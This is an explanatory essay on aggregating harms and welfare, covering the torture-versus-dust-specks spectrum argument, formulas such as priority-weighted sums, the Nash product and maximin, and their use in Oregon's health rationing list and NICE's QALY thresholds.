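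So someone who finds a million specks absurdly few can agree with every step in the table and still hold that no population that will ever exist could have enough specks to outweigh a torture. But they can't say that no number would be enough. Even a small departure from simple multiplication makes a large difference. If each 1% cut requires 1.7% more victims, it takes about 12 billion specks to balance one torture, more than one for every person alive.

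Norcross also doubts the intuition about Temkin's long lives. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of an eighty-year life. He thinks life A would clearly not seem worse than life Y if the torture came in ten-second bursts every five years. Temkin replies that the lives might not need to be so long. We can get from red to violet in twelve steps, each a fairly small change of colour, and if pain works like colour, twelve doublings would turn two years into only 8,192 years.

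Norcross answers that we can't learn from the colours whether a year of one pain is better than two years of the next. The arithmetic supports him, because twelve equal steps can cover a millionfold range of intensity only if each removes more than two thirds of the remaining pain. With reductions that large, it is not obvious that doubling the duration makes things worse.

Bentham's Bulldog has a more general reason for trusting the premises over the verdict about torture. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that applies to a hundred cases will appear to fail in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. But "no number of trivial harms outweighs a grave one" is also a principle with many applications, and a defender could use the same reasoning to explain away its implausible results in the spectrum.

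### Giving up transitivity

Temkin once concluded that "better than" isn't transitive. He now says only that transitivity conflicts with two other judgments that are very hard to give up, and he can't bring himself to reject any of the three.

His point that different considerations can matter in different comparisons applies to pains as well. When two pains are close in intensity, we roughly multiply intensity by duration, but when we compare torture with a mosquito bite, we ask what each would do to a person's life. On this view, how good an outcome is depends on what we compare it with. A utility function gives each outcome a fixed score, so choosing to write one rules out this response.

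An agent could compare outcomes in pairs instead of using a utility function. Suppose it agrees with every step in the table but also thinks the specks are better than the torture. If it starts with the specks, in the last row, and can move up one row at a time, it will accept each move, because it regards a tenth as many victims in very slightly worse pain as an improvement. After 1,375 moves it reaches one person under torture, which it considers worse than where it started. If it can see all the outcomes at once, it finds each one worse than some other, as Norcross's trolley driver did with his three buttons.

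The agent still needs a way to choose from the whole list. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to identify the best option in a spectrum, and that they do not depend on whether one accepts transitivity. If that is right, the agent can't work out what to do just by rejecting transitivity.

Bentham's Bulldog points out that the trolley driver's ranking also conflicts with the natural assumption that if each part of one package is better than the matching part of another, and the parts don't affect each other, the whole package is better. The driver ranks the death above the broken legs, the broken legs above the headaches, and the headaches above the death. We can then compare the death plus the broken legs with the broken legs plus the headaches. If we match the death with the broken legs, and the broken legs with the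 headaches, the first package is better on both counts. If we match the broken legs with themselves and the death with the headaches, the second package is better.

He also responds to people who would escape money pumps by looking ahead. They would have to turn down a trade they want because it would lead to further trades they would also want, and he finds it hard to believe that this could count against a trade.

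The puzzle remains even without transitivity. We can compare each kind of pain directly with one person's torture and ask whether it would be worse if enough people suffered it. For pain 99% as intense as the torture, the answer is surely yes. For specks, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to answer no. So somewhere in the series there is a pain that could outweigh the torture if enough people had it, followed by a pain 1% milder that could not, however many people had it. Bentham's Bulldog borrows this point from the philosophical literature, and it seems to me the best reason for thinking that people who give up transitivity lose a lot and gain little.

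### Rejecting one of the steps

The remaining option is to say that at some step things don't get worse. This gives harms above that step lexical priority over harms below it, and defenders of this option have to say where the step falls.

Norcross considers putting the break at death. One death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this could believe it. Ordinary people are less reluctant than he expects, since most respondents in Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment put ten dying patients ahead of any number with severe chronic headaches. But death also comes in degrees, because everyone dies eventually and those who die early may lose fifty years or a minute. We can build a series of early deaths in which each person loses slightly less life than the one before. If every early death is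 worse than any number of mutilations, then so is losing the last minute of one's life. If only some early deaths are, there is a break between two almost equal losses of life.

Others put the break between milder and more severe pains. Elif, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post, argues that pain comes in about five levels, from ignorable to annihilating, because the nervous system evolved to sort threats by urgency. For example, heat receptors open at about 44 °C, and the signal to the brain changes from a warning about heat to an alarm about damage. Elif would add up pains within a level but never let lower-level pains outweigh higher-level ones.

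The temperatures are Elif's rough sketch, but if felt pain does come in a few separate levels, the fine series at the start of this section doesn't exist for humans. That is a better defence than simply insisting on a break. But we can still pass gradually from one level to the next by changing how long people spend at each. We start with one person who spends an hour at level 5, then replace this with ten people who each spend 59 minutes at level 5 and a great many hours at level 4, then a hundred people with 58 minutes, and so on. Eventually we remove the last minute at level 5, and Elif has to say that no amount of level 4 pain outweighs its removal.

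Elif accepts this kind of result, and would prevent a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of one second at level 5 rather than the certainty of 10¹⁰⁰ years at level 4. Another commenter then asked about a much smaller difference. If a hand in 53 °C water reaches level 5 after a minute, would Elif accept 59.9 seconds for everyone on Earth to avoid a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that one person suffers 60.1 seconds? Elif replied, "Still thinking about it." The commenter's own view has an implication that is no more comfortable. Asked about reincarnation, the commenter would choose ten minutes of unbearable agony over an infinite time in which life is slightly worse than nothing.

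Two days later the blogger answered other readers in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*. One of them, Avi Parrack, observed that small changes often have large effects in nature. If you warm a thimble of water very slightly while adding more water, and repeat this often enough, the thimble ends up empty. The blogger replied that heat makes water evaporate, whereas nothing comparable happens when a pain gets slightly milder, so the lexical view must simply assign enormous importance to a tiny difference.

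Another reader, Raph, suggested a break where pain becomes unbearable. This is perhaps the most natural place for one, since a person in unbearable pain would do anything to make it stop. The blogger answers that whether someone can bear a pain might depend on the colour of the light in the room. If it did, changing the light could matter more than adding any number of people in barely bearable agony.

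Raph also pointed out that rejecting Replacement commits people to less than Bentham's Bulldog had claimed. They can say that a thousand pains above the break outweigh any number below it, but that a single one doesn't. Suppose we replace the thousand one at a time, each with a billion slightly milder pains. If every replacement made things worse, a trillion milder pains would be worse than the original thousand, which contradicts the view. So at least one replacement doesn't make things worse, even though the first replacement, which was exactly like it, did. The two differ only in how many other people, perhaps in other galaxies, are in each kind of pain. Economists use the term "separability" for the requirement that such unaffected people should make no difference.

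Functions with a ceiling also have this problem. Ibrahim Dagher, who disagrees with the blogger, defends what he calls bounded aggregation, on which the total badness of any one kind of pain approaches a limit, as N/(N+1) does. If we multiply N/(N+1) by intensity and apply the result to the table, the badness rises from 0.50 to 0.90 to 0.970, then drops to 0.969 at the third step. This function therefore ranks a thousand people at 97% of torture as better than a hundred people at 98%.

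Using N/(N+K) with a larger constant K delays the break. But K must be below a million for one torture to outweigh any number of specks, so the break comes at the ninth step at the latest. At that step, a billion people at 91.4% of torture count as less bad than a hundred million at 92.3%. Other bounded functions can put the break further down, where the pains are milder, but none can avoid it. Bounding also means that if enough people far away are already being tortured, one more victim adds less badness than the first speck did.

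### Vague breaks and unranked neighbours

Many people's first reaction is that the argument must be a trick like the sorites paradox. In a line of a thousand people, the first is 2.5 metres tall and each of the others is a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, so the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is tall. The usual explanation is that "tall" is vague. Perhaps "worse" is vague too, and the spectrum has a break with no exact location.

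Parfit and Rachels objected that the two arguments differ, because each step in a sorites argument is supposed to make no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument makes things worse. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, shows how to turn a spectrum argument into a sorites argument. Thomas uses pleasures as the example, but the method works equally well for pains. Call a pain weighty if some number of people suffering it would be worse than one person's torture. A pain 99% as intense as torture is weighty. If a pain is weighty, so is one that is 1% milder. Therefore specks are weighty. Each step now assumes that a small change makes no difference to whether a pain is weighty, as in the case of height.

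Thomas explains how supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, handles such arguments. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable sharp meanings, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose there are 500 acceptable places to draw the line for "weighty". Each meaning has a line somewhere, so it is true that there is a break. But the line is in a different place on each meaning, so it isn't true of any particular step that the break is there. Each of those 500 steps holds on 499 of the meanings, which explains why it seems so convincing, but a chain of 1,375 steps can still lead from a true statement to a false one.

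Thomas also describes a spectrum argument that vagueness certainly solves. In it, one pleasure outdoes another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. A pleasure that is slightly less intense but twice as long seems to outdo the original, unless the small drop makes it no longer ecstatic. The difficulty comes entirely from the vagueness of "ecstatic". Thomas doesn't claim that vagueness solves every spectrum argument, but the example shows that the structural difference Parfit and Rachels noticed can't be a decisive objection.

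Some philosophers say instead that certain neighbours in the series are unranked, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. This breaks the chain too, but as Thomas notes, it doesn't explain why the milder pain with more victims seemed worse to nearly everyone. Thomas suggests combining the two ideas, so that it is nearly true at each step that things get worse, although some neighbours are unranked.

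Vagueness makes the lexical view more believable as an account of what "worse" means, but a utility function still needs a number for every outcome, so its designer has to pick one of the 500 places. Lawmakers do something similar when they set a voting age, but very little depends on whether a person votes at 17 or 18. Here, a 1% difference in pain determines whether any number of victims could be enough.

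An agent without a utility function doesn't escape this either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up one setting, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At 1000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross suggests giving him three buttons, "Yes", "No" and "It's Indeterminate", and asking at each setting whether it feels the same as 0. There will be a first setting at which he doesn't press "Yes". Likewise, if we ask an agent about every step in our series, and it doesn't say that all of them make things worse, there will be a first step where its answer changes. (An agent can also treat some options as unranked when it acts, though it then needs a rule for choosing between them.)

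### Parfit's million choices

Parfit offers a different test of the refusal to add up small benefits. A million people face a million choices, one about each person. In each, they can give that person one more year of life or give everyone one more minute. Considered alone, a minute seems too trivial to outweigh a year.

If they always choose the year, each person gains one year, compared with a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, if they always choose the minutes. Always helping the one person with the most at stake therefore leaves everyone nearly eleven months worse off. The same is true if the choices are between preventing a year of pain and preventing a minute of pain.

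A defender can reply that the whole series is a different choice from any one of its members. Fifty doses of a painkiller within an hour can be harmful even though each alone would be fine, because the doses interact in the body. The extra minutes and years don't interact, but the defender has a better reason for treating the series differently. In a single choice, one person stands to lose a year and nobody else stands to lose more than a minute. When a community chooses a policy for all million cases, nobody has a complaint against the minutes, because everyone gains more from them. Someone who cares about the complaints of individuals can consistently favour the year in the first situation and the minutes in the second. But they need to know which situation they are in, which is difficult if the choices arrive one at a time and nobody knows how many will follow.

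This reply works less well for a utility function, which ranks outcomes. Changing the choices one by one turns the outcome in which the community always chose the year into one in which it always chose the minutes. The second outcome is better for everyone, so its score should be higher. The score must then rise with at least one change, and each change takes a year from one person to give everybody a minute. A function that respects what is better for everyone therefore can't favour the year in all such choices regardless of the others. It can favour the year in an isolated choice only if the value of giving everyone a minute depends on how many other minutes and years people receive.

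Parfit's argument uses no number larger than a million, so we can't blame its result on a poor grasp of huge numbers. But it doesn't transfer easily to death and headaches. Suppose 700,000 people face 700,000 choices, each between saving a different one of them from death and sparing everyone an hour of mild headache. If they always save the life, everyone lives with a headache for about eighty years. If they always prevent the headaches, everyone dies. Most people would probably rather live with the headache. If so, always saving the life is better for everyone. Adding more people and choices wouldn't reverse the result, because an eighty-year life contains only about 700,000 hours.

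## Choosing a formula for combining welfare

Suppose everyone's welfare is 100, and an agent can prevent only one of two misfortunes. Either one person will fall to 10, or N other people will each fall to 99.99. How large must N be before the agent should protect the N people?

Most candidate formulas convert each person's welfare with some increasing function $g$ and add up the results:

$$U(x) = \sum_i g(W_i(x)).$$

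The one person's fall then costs $g(100) - g(10)$, and the small falls together cost N times $g(100) - g(99.99)$. The two are equally bad when

$$N = \frac{g(100) - g(10)}{g(100) - g(99.99)}.$$

If $g$ gives a finite number for each of these levels, then some finite number N of small losses outweighs the large one. The designer can change N by choosing a different $g$ of this kind, but can't make the large loss outweigh every number of small ones.

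### The plain sum

Utilitarians use the simplest version, $g(W) = W$. The one person loses 90 and each of the others loses 0.01, so the two misfortunes balance at N = 9,000.

The usual argument for the sum is that a unit of welfare matters equally whoever receives it. Harsanyi's theorem provides another argument, from premises about risk. John Rawls objected that adding up gains and losses treats separate people like parts of one large person. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, replies that if each person matters independently, then five people being tortured to death should be five times as bad as one. That is a good argument against any formula that gives the fifth victim less weight than the first. But it doesn't favour the plain sum over the other formulas of the form above, since they all count five equal losses from the same starting point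 as five times as bad as one.

The sum's main fault is that it ignores how welfare is distributed. It is the same for two people at 100 as for one at 190 and one at 10, and it rises if a person at 100 loses 90 so that another can gain 91.

### Priority-weighted sums

A priority-weighted sum counts a gain for more the worse off its recipient is. The most common family comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure income inequality:

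$$g(W) = \frac{W^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \ \text{ if } \alpha \neq 1, \qquad g(W) = \ln W \ \text{ if } \alpha = 1.$$

The parameter α, which is zero or higher, sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When α is zero, the formula is the plain sum. A small gain to a person at level $W$ has weight $W^{-\alpha}$, so a gain to someone at 10 counts 10 times as much as the same gain to someone at 100 if α is 1, and 100 times as much if α is 2.

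Arthur Okun's leaky bucket is one way to choose α. He imagined moving money from rich to poor in a bucket that leaks, and asked how much leakage we would tolerate. If we move a little welfare from someone at 100 to someone at 10, the transfer is worthwhile under α = 1 as long as less than 90% leaks out, and under α = 2 as long as less than 99% does. People's answers about money don't directly apply to welfare, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. When we apply the formula to welfare, α represents how much more the same benefit matters when the recipient has little welfare.

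| Formula | N at which the misfortunes balance |
|---|---|
| Plain sum (α = 0) | 9,000 |
| Square roots (α = 0.5) | about 13,675 |
| Logarithms (α = 1) | about 23,025 |
| α = 2 | 89,991 |
| α = 3 | about 495,000 |
| α = 8 | about 14 billion |
| Maximin and leximin | none |

The tipping point exists for every finite α, but at α = 8 it is higher than the number of people alive. Fleurbaey lists combining a bounded population with strong inequality aversion as one way to avoid giving the worst-off absolute priority. However, an agent with α = 8 would take one unit of welfare from someone at 100 to give someone at 10 a fifty-millionth of a unit. Anyone who finds maximin too extreme will probably object to this too.

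Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, point out that priority weighting shares a questionable property with utilitarianism: trivial benefits to enough of the best-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person.

Priority weights also depend on how well off people are, which is different from how much they stand to lose. Suppose the one person would fall from 190 to 100, again a loss of 90, while the others fall from 100 to 99.99. With logarithms, the tipping number is then about 6,400, lower than for the plain sum. So these formulas don't capture the view that the difference in size is itself a reason not to impose one large loss to prevent many tiny ones.

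### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies everyone's welfare together. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the Nash product ranks outcomes in which everyone's welfare is positive exactly as α = 1 does. In the example, the one person's fall multiplies the product by 0.1 and each small fall multiplies it by 0.9999, so it takes about 23,025 small falls to lower the product as much as the one person's fall does.

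The formula comes from the study of bargaining. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two parties should settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. The formula is attractive partly because it doesn't require a common unit. When we multiplied Ben's numbers for the holiday cities by ten, maximising the sum now meant sending him to Cardiff. The product is 7.5 whoever goes there, so the tie remains.

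The formula requires a meaningful zero for each person. Suppose we add 100 to everyone's welfare, so that either one person falls from 200 to 110 or N people fall from 200 to 199.99. The tipping number drops to about 11,956, although nobody's loss has changed. In a negotiation, the zero is each person's welfare if no agreement is reached. An agent choosing between a death and many headaches has no such outcome, so its designer must choose a zero on other grounds.

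Suppose we set zero at death, and the one person would fall to 0 instead of 10. The product is then zero, so no number of small losses is as bad, which may be the answer many people want. But a product with two zeros is also zero, so the agent would rank one death as equal to a million and, after one death, would see no reason to prevent another. Negative welfare is worse still, since two people at −5 contribute a factor of +25. Every priority-weighted sum with α of at least 1 also fails at zero, because $g(0)$ is minus infinity.

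### Maximin and leximin

Maximin scores an outcome by the welfare of its worst-off person. An outcome where one person falls to 10 scores 10, while one where N people fall to 99.99 scores 99.99 however large N is, so the agent always protects the one person.

Rawls made maximin famous by arguing that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would choose institutions that make the worst position as good as possible. His argument was about a society's basic institutions and resources such as income and liberties, so using maximin as a formula for welfare in every choice goes well beyond it.

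Maximin's fault is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Under maximin, raising one person from 10 to 10.01 is better than raising a billion people from 11 to 100. Even someone who thinks the number of people affected never matters might object, because each of the billion would gain far more than the one. Maximin and anti-aggregation agree in the opening example only because the person who would lose the most would also end up the worst off.

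Leximin adds a rule for ties to maximin. Maximin ranks (10, 50) and (10, 90) equally, while leximin ranks (10, 90) higher because the second person is better off. For any fixed pair of outcomes with positive welfare, a priority-weighted sum gives the same ranking as leximin once α is large enough. No single-number score can represent leximin when welfare can vary continuously, but any finite list of outcomes can be numbered in leximin order.

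### A sum with an upper bound

Capping total welfare with a formula such as S/(S + 1,000), where S is the sum of everyone's welfare, affects choices only when there is risk. The formula never reaches 1, but it always rises with S, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as S. A designer who wants small harms to add up only to a point would therefore still get a tipping number of 9,000.

To change the ranking of certain outcomes, the cap must apply to each kind of harm separately. Suppose that when $n$ people each lose $h$, the harm counts as

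$$h \cdot \frac{n}{n+K},$$

and we add up these amounts over the different sizes of loss. The misfortunes balance at N = 9,000K/(K − 8,999) if K is above 8,999. With K at a million, that is about 9,082 people. With K at 20,000 it is about 16,362, and with K at 10,000 it is 89,910. When K is 8,999 or less, no number of the small losses is enough.

With K at 8,999, two people who each lose 50 still outweigh one who loses 90. This is partial aggregation in a single formula, but it has the same faults in the spectrum as other forms of bounded aggregation.

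The result also depends on which losses we treat as the same kind. Suppose the N people's losses all differ very slightly around 0.01. If each size of loss has its own cap, no two of these people share a cap, and the misfortunes again balance at about 9,000 people. The designer can avoid this by grouping losses into bands, each with its own cap. But then moving one person's loss slightly across the edge of a band changes how much it counts.

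### Separability

Separability requires that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how the options rank. The plain sum and the priority-weighted sums satisfy it because an unaffected person adds the same amount to the scores of both options. The Nash product also satisfies it, as long as everyone's welfare is positive.

Maximin violates separability. If we add a bystander whose welfare is 5 whatever the agent does, the worst-off person is at 5 in both outcomes, so maximin now ranks the two outcomes equally. Leximin satisfies separability because, after the tie at 5, it compares 10 with 99.99.

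Formulas that weight people by their rank violate it too. In the standard Gini ranking, as Fleurbaey and colleagues describe it, the best-off person's welfare has weight 1, the next person's has weight 3, and so on up to 2n − 1 for the worst-off of n people. If only the N + 1 people in the example exist, the many outweigh the one once N reaches 17,999. If another eight billion people have a welfare of 100, this threshold falls to about 9,000, even though the choice doesn't affect those eight billion.

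Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three people, any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that is separable and rises with each person's welfare can be written as a sum of functions, one for each person's welfare. If the ranking also treats everyone alike, the functions are the same and the sum is $\sum g(W_i)$. So a designer who wants a ranking in which no number of small losses outweighs a large one must give up separability or continuity, or let $g$ change with the size of the population.

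Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a ranking that isn't separable, the geometric Gini. Its weights double at each rank from the best-off person to the worst-off (1, 2, 4, 8, and so on), so the worst-off person's weight is larger than everyone else's combined. Under this ranking, the small losses never outweigh the large one, but large gains to others can outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off person. However, copying the population can reverse the order of two outcomes. For example, (5, 5) scores 15 and (3, 10) scores 16, so the second is better. With two copies of each person, (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66, so the first is better. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that, given a few standard conditions, limits of this kind on when small losses can outweigh a large one lead to absolute priority for the worst-off.

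Separability is also useful in practice, because without it an agent evaluating a policy may need to know how well off everyone else is, including past generations. Fleurbaey accepts this, since he would drop separability to escape several impossibility results. He suggests working out a theory for the whole population of living beings, then approximating it for local decisions with fixed parameters taken from that theory. This seems workable for a government department that revises its parameters every few years, but most of the ethical judgments would be built into those parameters, and somebody would have to estimate how well off past generations were.

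### An experiment on the sum and the product

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people's judgments fit the sum or the Nash product better. Americans on Mechanical Turk were asked to imagine that the local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life, for three equal-sized groups. In one scenario, the first proposal would save one group $51 per visit and the other two $1 each. The second would save the groups $1, $101 and $101, and the third would save each group $51. The second has the largest sum (203), and the third has the largest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second).

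Each respondent saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, both charts, or only the numbers. In each condition, 102 people gave 216 answers about scenarios in which the formulas disagreed. Moore and colleagues also tested language models, giving them written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

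| | Chose the product's favourite (formulas disagree) | Chose the sum's favourite (formulas disagree) | Chose the shared favourite (formulas agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with charts | 67–76% | 11–18% | 64–76% |
| People without charts | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4 with descriptions | 83–93% | 0% | 45–65% |
| GPT-4 without descriptions | 88% | 0% | 40% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every cell. People clearly preferred the proposal with the highest product, even when they saw only the chart representing the sum. But when they saw no charts, 29% chose the proposal that had neither the highest product nor the highest sum, which suggests that many found the numbers hard to follow.

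The main set of scenarios is also narrow. Every outcome in it is 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives everyone 51. The headline result is therefore that people prefer an equal gain for everyone to a larger total that leaves one group with almost nothing. Maximin also recommends the equal gain. Moore and colleagues found the same trend in a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. They also report that people preferred the product to maximin.

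They also compared the product with a sum that carries a penalty for gaps between groups. Where the two formulas recommended different proposals, people favored the product's. But with a fairly light penalty (0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), both formulas recommended the same proposal in every scenario, so we can't tell from people's answers which formula is closer to their views.

The summaries published in 2024 describe the models differently. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024), a conference abstract, reports that people and capable models both prefer the product. The workshop version of *Intuitions of Compromise* reaches the same conclusion and adds that models of different sizes differed markedly. The abstract of the full paper, from October 2024, instead stresses "important misalignment between model and human preferences". The data support both statements.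 GPT-4 favoured the product even more often than people did, but when the formulas agreed on the best option, it chose that option less reliably than people who saw charts. Without charts or descriptions, people and GPT-4 did about equally badly, so part of the misalignment may come from how much the charts helped people.

Moore and colleagues estimated how often the choice of formula would matter in three existing data sets about moral judgments. The formulas gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one data set, 3 of 291 in another and 89 of 12,600 in the third, which is between 0.7% and 1.5% of the cases in each.

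In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people whether two "rational" outcomes were moral. More than 80% judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. The paper discusses both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, which are different ideas, so it is unclear how much these results count against ranking outcomes by the product.

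The experiment doesn't answer the main question in the headache case, because the groups were always the same size and no scenario set a small benefit for a huge number of people against a large benefit for one. In any case, both formulas aggregate fully, meaning that enough small benefits can outweigh a large one.

### Oregon's priority list

Governments have used a plain sum to ration health care. The ranking Oregon's commission tested in 1990 started from a computer printout of about 3,000 medical procedures, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Oregon debates medical rationing* (1990). If a state pays for treatments starting with those that cost least per QALY, and continues until its money runs out, it gets roughly the largest total of QALYs its budget can buy.

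Suppose one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, while another costs $10,000 and yields one QALY. They rank equally, because $10,000 gives either a hundred people the small benefit or one person the large one. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, use this example to explain the commission's most notorious result. They report that caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp ranked about as high as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy. The list compared an operation with all the teeth that dentists could cap for the same money, so it never implied that one tooth matters more than one life.

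The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that people objected to the list because of a "rule of rescue", which gives priority to saving people in immediate danger regardless of cost-effectiveness. If he was right, better data would not have removed their objection. Baron and Ubel suggest two further explanations.

One explanation is that people focus mostly on the benefit per patient when they look at a finished list, and neglect the cost. Seventy people rated 16 treatments with the cost in view, and each then saw a ranking based on their own ratings. Two thirds wanted to change it, and they tended to move up the expensive and highly beneficial treatments, though the tendency was weak, with average correlations of about 0.1.

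The other explanation is that people overstate how bad minor conditions are. In an earlier study by Ubel and colleagues, respondents had rated life with a ganglion cyst at 92 on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for perfect health. Taken literally, this means curing 13 cysts does more good than saving a life. People were less inclined to revise the list if they were first asked whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. So a bad ranking can come from bad ratings as well as from adding them up. But better ratings would only raise the number of cysts needed to outweigh a life, which wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no number of cysts should outweigh one.

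The commission then grouped treatments into broad categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Treatments that barely improve a patient's life came last. Within each category, commissioners ranked treatments using data on outcomes and their own judgment. In the summer of 1991, legislators agreed to pay for the first 587 of 709 treatments (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The first treatment they left out was surgery for a slipped disc.

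The federal government rejected the plan a year later. According to the US health department's *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992), the main reason was that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people. The same objection applies to QALYs in general. If a year with a disability counts as 0.7 of a healthy year, then saving a disabled person's life yields fewer QALYs than saving the life of someone in full health with the same life expectancy.

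Oregon began using its list in February 1994 and started work on a new method in December 2005, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* (2006). The new method has nine ranked categories and a formula for ordering treatments within them. The State of Oregon says that commissioners score each treatment for its effects on healthy life, suffering and the wider population, for how vulnerable the affected group is and, in two categories, for whether it prevents complications. They add these scores, then multiply the total by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for it.

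Cost now comes lexically last, so it only breaks ties. Commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of the results by hand, compared with more than 70% under the previous method. The new formula therefore fits their judgments better, which is unsurprising because they chose its categories and weights. But they gave up the 1990 ranking's one clear rationale, which was to get the most health from a fixed budget.

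### Quality-adjusted life years in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) still adds up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), with some weights, when it decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. Analysts multiply each year of life by a number for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and add up the results. Four years at 0.5 make two QALYs. A statistical model calculates the quality number from answers to the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about patients' health. NICE's old model relied on data from the early 1990s (NICE, 2026).

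NICE has since adopted a new model. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) warns on behalf of the pharmaceutical industry that the change could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve patients' lives without extending them. Changing the inputs can therefore change how treatments rank, even if the formula stays the same.

NICE compares a medicine's extra cost with its extra QALYs. Under the old rules, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine was supposed to cost less than £20,000 per additional QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 a medicine did not count as cost-effective. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000 after a government decision. NICE expects this to bring three to five more approvals a year.

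If the aim is to maximise total QALYs, a higher threshold can reduce that total, because the money has to come from other care. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*, puts the cost of the trade deal behind the change at about £3 billion. According to York University research she cites, that money could produce 618,000 QALYs through prevention, about three times as many as through treatment. These figures imply roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. If they are right, £25,000 spent on a medicine at the bottom of the new range buys one QALY and displaces existing treatment that would have produced about 1.7.

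NICE departs from the plain sum by giving extra weight to severe conditions. When it introduced this "severity modifier" in 2022, it based the weight on how many QALYs patients can expect to lose compared with other people of their age and sex. A QALY gained counted as 1.2 if the loss was at least 12 QALYs or 85% of the QALYs they would otherwise expect, and as 1.7 if it was at least 18 QALYs or 95%. So if the expected losses from two conditions fell on either side of 18 QALYs, a difference of one day in full health could change the value of a treatment by more than 40%.

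pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* notes that the higher threshold increases the effect of the modifier. With a weight of 1.7, the old range was equivalent to £34,000–£51,000 per unweighted QALY, and the new one is equivalent to £42,500–£59,500. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000–£300,000, because such medicines are hard to develop and test. This is not a priority weight in the sense of the Atkinson family, since two equally ill patients can fall under different thresholds only because one disease is rarer.

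None of these weights removes the tipping point. If a death at 20 gets NICE's highest weight and Luptakova and Voorhoeve's mild lifelong ailments get no extra weight, it takes 1,700 ailments instead of 1,000 to balance the death.

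## A theorem on small gains to many and large losses to few

Under the geometric Gini, tiny gains to others never outweigh a large loss to the worst-off person, but copying the population can reverse the rankings. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Fleurbaey and the economist Bertil Tungodden showed why it is so hard to do better.

Suppose that tiny gains to any number of well-off people never justify a much larger loss to the worst-off person. Suppose also that copying everyone never changes how two outcomes rank. Given a few background conditions, we then have to accept maximin, which ranks outcomes by their worst-off person. Maximin justifies taking large amounts of welfare from any number of people to give the worst-off person slightly more. Fleurbaey and Tungodden call this the tyranny of non-aggregation, in contrast to the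 tyranny of aggregation, which is the sacrifice of the worst-off person for tiny gains to many others.

### The conditions

One way to state the theorem is that no transitive ranking meets all five conditions in the table. This holds even for rankings that leave some outcomes unranked. Each number in the examples is one person's welfare.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | An outcome is better if everyone is better off in it | (2, 4, 6) is better than (1, 3, 5) |
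| Pigou-Dalton transfer | Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the recipient the better-off of the two, doesn't make things worse | (7, 5, 2) is at least as good as (9, 5, 0) |
| Replication invariance | Copying everyone the same number of times doesn't change the ranking | (1, 5, 1, 5) and (2, 3, 2, 3) must rank in the same order as (1, 5) and (2, 3) |
| Minimal non-aggregation | A large enough gain to a very badly off person outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off people, however many there are | (5, 199, …, 199) is at least as good as (2, 200, …, 200) |
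| Minimal aggregation | At some population size, large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person | (2, 200, 200, 200, 200) is at least as good as (3, 100, 100, 100, 100) |

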